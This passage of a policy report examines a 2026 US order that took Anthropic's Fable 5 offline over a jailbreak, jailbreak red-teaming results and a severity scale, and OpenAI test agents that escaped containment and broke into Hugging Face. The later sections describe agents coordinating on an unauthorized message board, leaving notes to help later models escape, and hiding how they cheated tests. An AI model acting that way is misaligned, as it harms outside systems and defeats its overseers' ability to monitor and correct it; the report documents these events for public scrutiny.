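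One argument for Commerce's side is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way, so it would be awkward for the company to claim that a model's answers reveal nothing about the model. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Because distillation takes so many questions, it would also justify limits on bulk use more easily than a ban on one student.

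Another argument is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled exports. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model writes attack code for a customer abroad, and the code is necessary for a controlled hacking tool, controlled information may have crossed the border. I don't think the same reasoning extends to a cover letter or a recipe, which the order also covered. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to justify the ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

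Finally, Congress wrote in the 2018 Act's statement of policy that the government should regulate the release of critical technologies "regardless of the nature of the underlying transaction", according to the U.S. Code. That favours a broad reading of the law, but Commerce would still have to show that a question and an answer amount to a "release".

The strength of the legal case therefore depends on who is using the model and what they get from it:

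| Situation | What reaches the foreign person | Strength of the case for control |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights | The model itself | Strong |
| A customer abroad gets working attack code | An answer that may count as controlled technology | Plausible, for that answer |
| A foreign student in Boston asks for help with an essay | Ordinary text | Weak |
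| A customer in Paris asks for the same help | Ordinary text | Weak, especially given the bureau's cloud opinions |

The government's strongest legal case is for a ban on foreign employees, which is also the measure most likely to backfire. Rozenshtein warns that the ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. It would also make it harder for American companies to hire foreign talent.

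### Discretion, speed and secrecy

Supporters of a broad power can point out that Anthropic cut off its users within about five hours of receiving the order letter. A public rule with a comment period would have taken far longer, and a foreign intelligence service could have used the model in the meantime. Secrecy can also be justified, because an official who explains a jailbreak in detail may teach it to attackers.

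Some people who disliked how the government used the power still want it to be able to block models. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before Bloomberg published the letter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* argues that the government must be able to block advanced models in extraordinary situations, but under clear standards that prevent impulsive decisions and political favouritism. Amodei had himself written days earlier that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks, with third-party assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions.

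The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that governments sometimes have to delay announcing enforcement actions, but objects that the public learned of the order, which affected millions of people, from Anthropic. It also objects that developers had no warning that export law might apply to them in this way. Just Security wanted the Commerce Department to publish guidance on the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

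I think the critics are right about this. The need for secrecy explains why officials would not publish the prompts Amazon's researchers used, but not why they published no criteria. The department could announce how dangerous a model must be before it acts, and this would not teach anyone how to make a model more dangerous.

The withdrawal letter of 30 June did little to fix the problem. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Even if Anthropic kept its promises, he could reimpose the controls "should circumstances change", a condition that could cover almost anything. The businesses that had lost access to the model had no say at any stage.

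Mayer Brown warns that any business offering AI over the cloud could face the same treatment as Anthropic, particularly if it sells tools that find software flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that a customer whose internal software automatically sends questions to a controlled model might commit a deemed export whenever a foreign employee uses that software. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

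At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not mean more national security. But he expected further rules on releasing frontier models, and said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

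### Other powers the government might have used

Commerce could have put the models, or models like them, on its public control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had added model weights to that list, but not remote access to a running model, so it would not have covered a customer's questions to one. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing it. So when officials wanted to control a model a year later, they had already given up the one rule written for that purpose.

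Mayer Brown suggests another public route, a holding category called 0Y521. Once officials had identified the technical features that concerned them, they could have used this category to publish a control that applied to every developer. That would have been fairer than a letter to Anthropic alone, and competitors would have known what was restricted. The department would still have had to explain why remote access counts as an export.

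The Treasury has a different power, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. This law applies to economic transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud services, according to the Harvard essay. The law is therefore better suited to a product that customers use remotely. But the Berman Amendment bars the government from using the law to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of an is-informed letter.

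The Berman Amendment may also restrict Commerce, although the essay treats it as a limit that the export regulations lack. Section 4817, which Lutnick cited, bars the secretary from using the section's emerging-technology power on technology described in the provision that contains the amendment. If a court decided that a model or its answers were informational materials, Lutnick could be unable to use Section 4817 and have to rely on the military-intelligence rule.

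A third possibility is Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting American information technology. President Trump issued it mainly to deal with technology coming into the country, so it is a poor fit for a ban on foreign access. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A California judge found the designation unlawful (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Even if the designation was lawful, excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain would not have kept a hacker abroad from using it.

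None of these options clearly fits. The better ones would have required officials to publish a rule that applied to everyone, which takes time they believed they didn't have. Rozenshtein says that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write a licensing framework with real standards and a defined process.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion, an American company that builds software for lawyers, filed a case in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working from Canada, and it claimed that losing Fable 5 had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued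 Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion also invoked the protection for informational materials.

Anthropic responded to the lawsuit by its customer Legion by saying it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the situation quickly. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later and that Legion then dropped its claims. By then, no judge had decided whether a question to a model can be an export.

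The next dispute could easily end the same way. As HSF Kramer concludes from Anthropic's experience, a developer that wants its product back has more to gain from negotiating than from a long court case. If officials lift an order once they have what they want, customers lose much of their reason to keep suing, and Commerce can use the same disputed power again.

Some senators have pressed the administration to settle the matter through legislation. In August, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration to explain its current policy within 30 days, in an unclassified response with a classified annex if necessary. The letter also urged it to work with Congress on a public framework for evaluating frontier models that would still let the government act quickly against genuine risks.

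HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown to let it collect information about users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can one day reliably sort users by nationality, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners. Most American customers would then keep their access, and officials would probably face less pressure at home to lift the order.

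## How serious was the jailbreak, and can severity be measured?

Even if the Commerce Department had the power to issue the June 2026 order, officials still needed a good reason to use it. The public evidence suggests that Amazon's researchers got little out of Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got from weaker models. But most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and Amazon does not appear to have published its report. Outsiders have checked some of the main claims and not others:

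| Claim | Who made it | Has anyone independent checked it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model underneath Fable 5 is unusually good at hacking | Officials and Anthropic | Yes. UK AISI tested Mythos |
| The jailbreak created a national security threat | Officials | No. The government has published no evidence |
| Weaker models can produce the same results | Anthropic and the signatories of an open letter | Not publicly, though an outside expert has read Amazon's report |
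| Fable 5's safeguards are very strong | Anthropic, which says CAISI agrees | Partly. UK AISI got past some of them |
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the new safeguards, according to Anthropic, but has published no figures |

### What the jailbreak gave an attacker

Officials feared that a cyber weapon would end up in foreign hands. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That worry had some basis. Anthropic's system card for the two models, a technical report on their abilities and safeguards, puts Mythos 5 far ahead of the older Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mythos was also the first model to complete both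 of the test ranges UK AISI uses to measure hacking ability.

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with classifiers in front of it, so a jailbreak that defeated the classifiers entirely would give the user something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic maintains that Amazon's researchers did not come close to that. It repeated their work and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

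These tests are good evidence about the results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the technique. The researchers had used code with known vulnerabilities, according to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. It isn't surprising that several models could find those. A harder test would apply the same jailbreak to code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find, and Anthropic describes no such test. It wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but that could be true even if nobody searched thoroughly for them.

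Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report." In her view, the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work, since programmers need help finding bugs, fixing them and checking the fixes. She has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and is one of the few outsiders known to have read the report. However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she later signed the open letter against the order.

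A group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, wrote that letter, dated 14 June. It had 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current and former heads of security, when SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* appeared. The signatories asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other models could do what Amazon had reported. They also argued that the order deprived defenders of a tool while Chinese developers were only months behind.

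The number of signatures adds little to the evidence about the jailbreak, because most signatories had probably never seen Amazon's report. The letter is more persuasive about what defenders need, a subject the signatories know well. Their phrase "not uniquely good" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, objected that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders had no access to Mythos.

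CAISI could have settled some of this, but it does not appear to have published anything about Fable 5. Its praise of the safeguards comes secondhand, from Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers "agree", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that they had "described" the safeguards as "extraordinarily strong", which could easily lead readers to think the words were CAISI's own. The government has been more open in the past. When CAISI's predecessor, US AISI, tested an upgraded Claude Sonnet model, it published a section on the model's safeguards that included the attack methods, grading and results (US AISI, 2024).

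### Can a developer block every jailbreak?

According to some press accounts, the White House wanted guardrails that nobody could get past. The Decoder called this impossible, and the published tests of Fable 5 mostly support that view.

Anthropic's safeguards stopped every offensive task when nobody was trying to evade them. The company then tested them with an automated attacker that had over 400 turns to attempt such tasks and could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. The attacker succeeded in 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 56.6 percent against Opus 4.8. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* takes these figures from the system card, where Anthropic cautions that the tasks were mostly simple. Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed against its production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

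People outside the company also tried, some of them through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a specific, fairly simple task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| 10a Labs | 20 hours | Failed to create ransomware |
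| Trajectory Labs | Five days | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser |
| UK AISI | A few hours | A jailbreak for single requests about finding and exploiting flaws |
| UK AISI | About two days in total | Extended the jailbreak to malicious actions over several steps, but completed no long attack |

The two laboratories tested Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards attached, and Trajectory Labs tested an earlier version of those safeguards. UK AISI tested the version Anthropic released, so its results are the most relevant to officials' concerns.

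UK AISI called its findings interim and warned against treating the hours as a measure of how robust the safeguards are. Its testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. It would therefore be wrong to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.5, for which, according to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak within six hours in April 2026. But the two results together show that skilled testers can get past at least some of two leading developers' safeguards within days. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers had already found a range of vulnerabilities in its earlier classifiers, before and after deployment.

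UK AISI's result is also awkward for Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A technique that works on single requests to find and exploit flaws sounds fairly close to one that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic could reply that the testers never completed a long attack, and that long attacks do the most damage. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "universal jailbreak", and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic and its partners are still working on a standard definition.

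Officials may also never have required a perfect model. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A developer can meet a demand for a fast response, unlike a demand for an unbreakable model. The Decoder also says that the severity of a breach and the speed of the response matter most. It notes that Amodei warned in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death". Officials who remembered that may have found it hard to accept his assurance that this one was minor.

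### What it costs to block more

Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. The first screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request, for signs of misuse. A second classifier then examines what the first flags and determines whether to block it. Either stage can miss an attack or block legitimate work, and adjusting them to miss fewer attacks usually blocks more legitimate work.

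Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin," and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. SecurityWeek reported that at least 95 percent of sessions at launch never triggered a block. The remaining sessions, up to 5 percent, include biology as well as cybersecurity, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many were false alarms. Security researchers ran into some, and Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that the model refused "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post."

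Anthropic reported that the classifier it trained after the order has a block rate of over 99 percent, but not how many more harmless requests it stops. That second figure could matter more, because harmless requests vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose that out of a million coding requests, 100 come from attackers using Amazon's technique. A 99 percent block rate stops 99 of them. If the classifier also blocks one extra harmless request in every 200, about 5,000 more harmless requests fail. That might be justified if the 99 blocked requests would otherwise have given attackers a dangerous ability, but Anthropic's own tests suggest the attackers would have gained very little.

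The 99 percent figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic has not published figures for other techniques. Moussouris had predicted that the problem "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been right about the harm to defenders but too pessimistic about blocking the technique.

When the new classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker could get much the same help from it unless its own safeguards intervene. The classifier may have done more to end the dispute with the government than to hinder attackers.

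This arrangement makes independent testing harder too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, which evaluators had to search to see which model had answered. Developers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous test that used harmless academic questions, warns that Anthropic can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model. Any outside measurement may therefore be out of date within weeks.

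### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor and officials called it a threat, and neither had an agreed standard to appeal to. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that speeds up experts significantly, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
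- **Breadth:** how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

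Reviewers add up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the step from CJS-3 to CJS-4 represents a much larger increase in danger than the step from CJS-1 to CJS-2. Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can make up for a low score on another. A public, easy technique with a modest capability gain could get the same total as an obscure technique with a large gain.

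Capability gain is the exception, because reviewers stop and call a jailbreak informational if it scores 0 on that axis, however easy or widely known it is.

Reviewers can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other findings. This makes sense because adding up scores can understate a single extreme danger. A narrow jailbreak scores nothing for breadth, but it could still be disastrous if it revealed a critical flaw in software that every bank uses. The rule also makes it harder for a developer to argue the level down afterwards, although the developer can still influence the scores that go into the total.

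### Two worked examples

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, so the capability gain and the severity are both large. In a third case, a model jailbroken today finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers could already do. The capability gain is therefore 0, the scoring stops, and the result is CJS-0.

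Amazon's finding rates CJS-0 by this report's own scoring, not Anthropic's or Amazon's. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the capability gain is 0, because weaker public models found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit. A gain of 0 makes the result CJS-0 regardless of the other three axes.

If an official rejected that evidence and gave even one point for capability gain, the other axes would come into play:

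- Breadth would score above 0, since the researchers found several vulnerabilities, but probably not very high, as there is no public evidence that the technique worked for other kinds of attack.
- Ease of weaponization would score fairly high. Moussouris called the technique simple, although she also wrote that the researchers did part of the work by hand.
- Discoverability would score high as well, because Amazon found the technique within days of the release and the press soon described it.

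A small disagreement about capability gain could therefore raise the rating well above the bottom of the scale. Anthropic and the government differed on this point in June, so they could have used the scale to decide what to test, but it would not have settled their disagreement.

Moussouris argued against the order by claiming that nobody could properly fix the problem, but under Anthropic's draft, the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the severity level. Anthropic's new classifier, which took about two weeks, weakens that reason.

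Even if the jailbreak scored low on severity, the safeguards could still have failed. In the same draft, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which Fable 5 should block. Amazon's researchers got exploit code in one case, but Anthropic described what they obtained as "routine defensive cybersecurity work." By Anthropic's own categories, the safeguards let through something they should have blocked, although the company can reasonably argue that the code was harmless because Haiku 4.5 could write it too.

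### Comparison with the scale for software flaws

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Log4Shell's base score was 10 and remains 10, because the base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall as attackers get better tools. Anthropic gives a 0 to a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell today, because the jailbreak adds nothing to the danger the flaw still poses to anyone who hasn't fixed it.

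The difference could still mislead a government. Suppose several developers' models can all write the same attack. Jailbreaking any one of them provides no capability gain over the others, so each developer can report a 0, even though attackers can do far more than they could two years earlier. Anthropic's scale suits a developer that wants to know whether its own model has made things worse, but an official responsible for the security of power companies also has to consider everything attackers can do with all the available models.

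The baseline also changes quickly. The Frontier Model Forum expects that some of today's advanced capabilities may become common defensive practice, and Anthropic's rules have already shifted in that direction. Its system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, states that the model will allow vulnerability discovery in source code, as Opus 5 does, though Anthropic still intends to block the same risky dual-use requests as before. So less than three months after the order, the company apparently permitted much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to obtain.

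Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a standard scale is most useful for problems that nobody will fully solve, because organizations have to choose which cases to deal with first. Before Anthropic attempted a scale for jailbreaks, *Quantifying the Unruly*, from the AI security company 0DIN, presented a system modeled on CVSS that scores them by severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

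### A developer's own yardstick

Anthropic has a conflict of interest in writing a scale to rate its own failures. It wants officials to leave its models online, and under its draft, a score of zero on capability gain is enough for a jailbreak to be rated informational. Anthropic also ran the only published comparison that would justify a zero for the jailbreak Amazon reported. Its partners in drafting the scale include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. Competitors have some reason to resist a scale that favors Anthropic, but all of them would benefit from one that makes government intervention rare.

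Outsiders often have only the developer's documents to work from. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assessed how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, and did not set out to test the models. Another commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that offensive cyber is not among the four threats in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework. The company therefore gives it no formal rating or threshold, even though cyber drove more of the changes in that month's risk report than anything else. The commentary also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and so could not have rated during that time.

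The draft is also vague about what should follow from a score. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, and a government would want to act before then. In June, officials asked Amodei to take a model offline, but the company does not commit to doing so at any severity level, and it proposes no level at which a government should step in.

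Anthropic has asked for criticism of the scale and invited other developers to join. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. As of early October 2026, there was no clear public sign that a government or a rival developer had adopted the scale, or that Anthropic had revised it. CAISI and UK AISI have both tested Fable 5's safeguards, so either would be well placed to run the capability-gain comparison itself and publish the result.

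## How did US officials respond when developers' own agents broke into outside systems?

In June 2026, the federal government took Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak that had apparently hurt nobody. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and no federal agency appears to have ordered OpenAI to do anything about it. Members of Congress sent letters, but OpenAI could choose how fully to answer them. Some state officials used subpoenas, which OpenAI couldn't simply ignore. California's eventual count of incidents was much larger than the one OpenAI had published.

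### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they escaped onto the internet. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions they took from 9 to 13 July, and they were inside its systems for about two and a half days. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets. It detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible, and a week later it acknowledged that they had also accessed accounts on four other services.

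The scale became clearer on 26 August, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI. However, the assessment mainly covered activity from 7 to 13 July and did not review OpenAI's own investigation.

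### The White House response

The White House was monitoring the incident, Revell (2026) reported on 23 July in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Officials may have done more in private. Sam Altman was reportedly about to show the White House OpenAI's most powerful model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*, reported that he and Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, were also due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. If those meetings took place, nobody appears to have published what Altman said about the break-in.

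Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained in August that the administration had overstepped with Anthropic and been too passive with OpenAI. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* quotes their warning that "the Federal Government cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge."

Officials did respond differently in June, but export controls would have done little here. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during the company's own test, and the main model involved was an internal one that no customer had received. A ban on foreign customers would not have stopped the test. Officials could still have publicly asked OpenAI to stop such tests, as 15 state attorneys general soon did.

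### What House members asked for

Andy Ogles, the Republican who had chaired the espionage hearing in 2025, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Altman on 31 July to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were worried that the agents had got past OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to notice in real time. Their letter set no deadline, but the committee's announcement, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), says they wanted the briefing as soon as possible.

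Ogles and Ramirez also pointed out that safeguards can stop defenders from using a model to investigate an attack. The five senators later gave an example, writing that Hugging Face "had to" rely on a Chinese model when responding to the break-in because of the guardrails on American ones. OpenAI had switched off some of its own guardrails for the test, so the attacking agents were less restricted than the American models available to defenders.

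On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 28 other members of Congress sent Altman a letter asking OpenAI to release its logs of the incident to the public (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The letter also asked the company to answer 23 questions by 24 August, many of them in several parts. The members wanted a roughly hour-by-hour account of when the agents reached the internet, when OpenAI found out, and when it stopped them. They also asked whether anyone had warned the company beforehand and whether, as Reuters had reported, any model had left notes to help later ones escape its controls.

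Casar's group also asked how many times in the past year a model that OpenAI used internally had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. They accused OpenAI of releasing a model in February that it rated high-risk for cybersecurity, without safeguards that its own rules required. OpenAI had justified this, they wrote, by saying the model could not operate independently for long periods, an argument that became much harder to make after what the agents did in July.

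House Democrats sent a companion letter to Anthropic, whose agents had also escaped test environments. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. In all, 51 House Democrats signed the two letters and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

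### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week late. Most of what is publicly known about the reply comes from his response two days later. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had mostly pointed him to material already public: a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a blog post, the METR and Redwood assessments, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

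That material was more damaging to OpenAI than a press release would have been. From it, Casar learned that agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. The company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests had continued both times. But he listed several questions that OpenAI had still not answered:

- how many times its models had gained unauthorized internet access during training or testing;
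- whether monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported;
- how it had classified the models' dangerous capabilities, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test;
- whether it had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency;
- what had happened to the credentials and data the agents took.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the raw logs, which could contain working attack techniques, unfixed flaws, or other people's passwords. Those reasons wouldn't explain why the company couldn't give Casar a number. According to him, a footnote in the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" but didn't describe or count them.

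Casar also refused to accept the outside assessment in place of the logs, writing that "six days of supervised access is not public release." He set a new deadline of 15 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published a fuller answer since.

### The senators and the auditors

By September, METR's assessment was the best account of the attack available outside OpenAI and Hugging Face. Two senators wrote to Altman on 9 September to ask how much OpenAI had let METR see.

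Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened a formal investigation and sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He asked for a timestamped timeline, the identity of every model involved, and an explanation of a second wave of attacks on OpenAI's own systems. He also requested source code, internal communications, and the company's agreements with its outside auditors. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he criticized OpenAI for having "redacted many important details" in its published report.

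Hawley's most specific complaint was about one internal model, which had taken part in 95 percent of the agents' attack activity. The auditors could read records of what the model had done, but they could not query it or test how it behaved.

Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue. METR had not established when OpenAI found out. The two security alerts Casar described partly support the accusation, since they show that OpenAI's systems had detected something. But they don't prove that anyone read them and understood what the agents were doing. The internal messages Hawley requested could show whether anyone did, which is probably why that request matters more than his others.

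Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a letter based partly on a discovery by outside researchers (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026). They had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. Blumenthal asked when the company found out, why it had not disclosed the activity, and whether it had given the auditors any data about the site. He set a deadline of 24 September for answers.

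Blumenthal also asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment, quoting an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while." He asked when the board committee responsible for safety and security had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. He also asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after acknowledging that the new model was harder to monitor.

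Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. This would have given the information to people able to interpret it, although the public might never have seen the results.

In a brief public response to the senators, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and "published a detailed report", according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The same week, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national regulation. Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) lists incident reporting among the rules OpenAI wanted. The company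 was asking Congress to make every developer report incidents when it had not yet told Casar how many it had had. It may reasonably have wanted its competitors to face the same obligation, but it could have disclosed its own count first.

OpenAI does not appear to have published replies to either Hawley or Blumenthal.

### A hearing without Altman

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. By contrast, when Congress invited Anthropic's chief executive the year before, the company sent Logan Graham in his place. Of the witnesses Liu names, only Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, had worked at OpenAI.

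The senators heard about the break-in mainly from METR's president, Chris Painter. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation and that some had spent days hiding how they cheated. He said the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to defeat the tests. Painter was well informed, but he could describe only the part of the incident that OpenAI had let his researchers examine.

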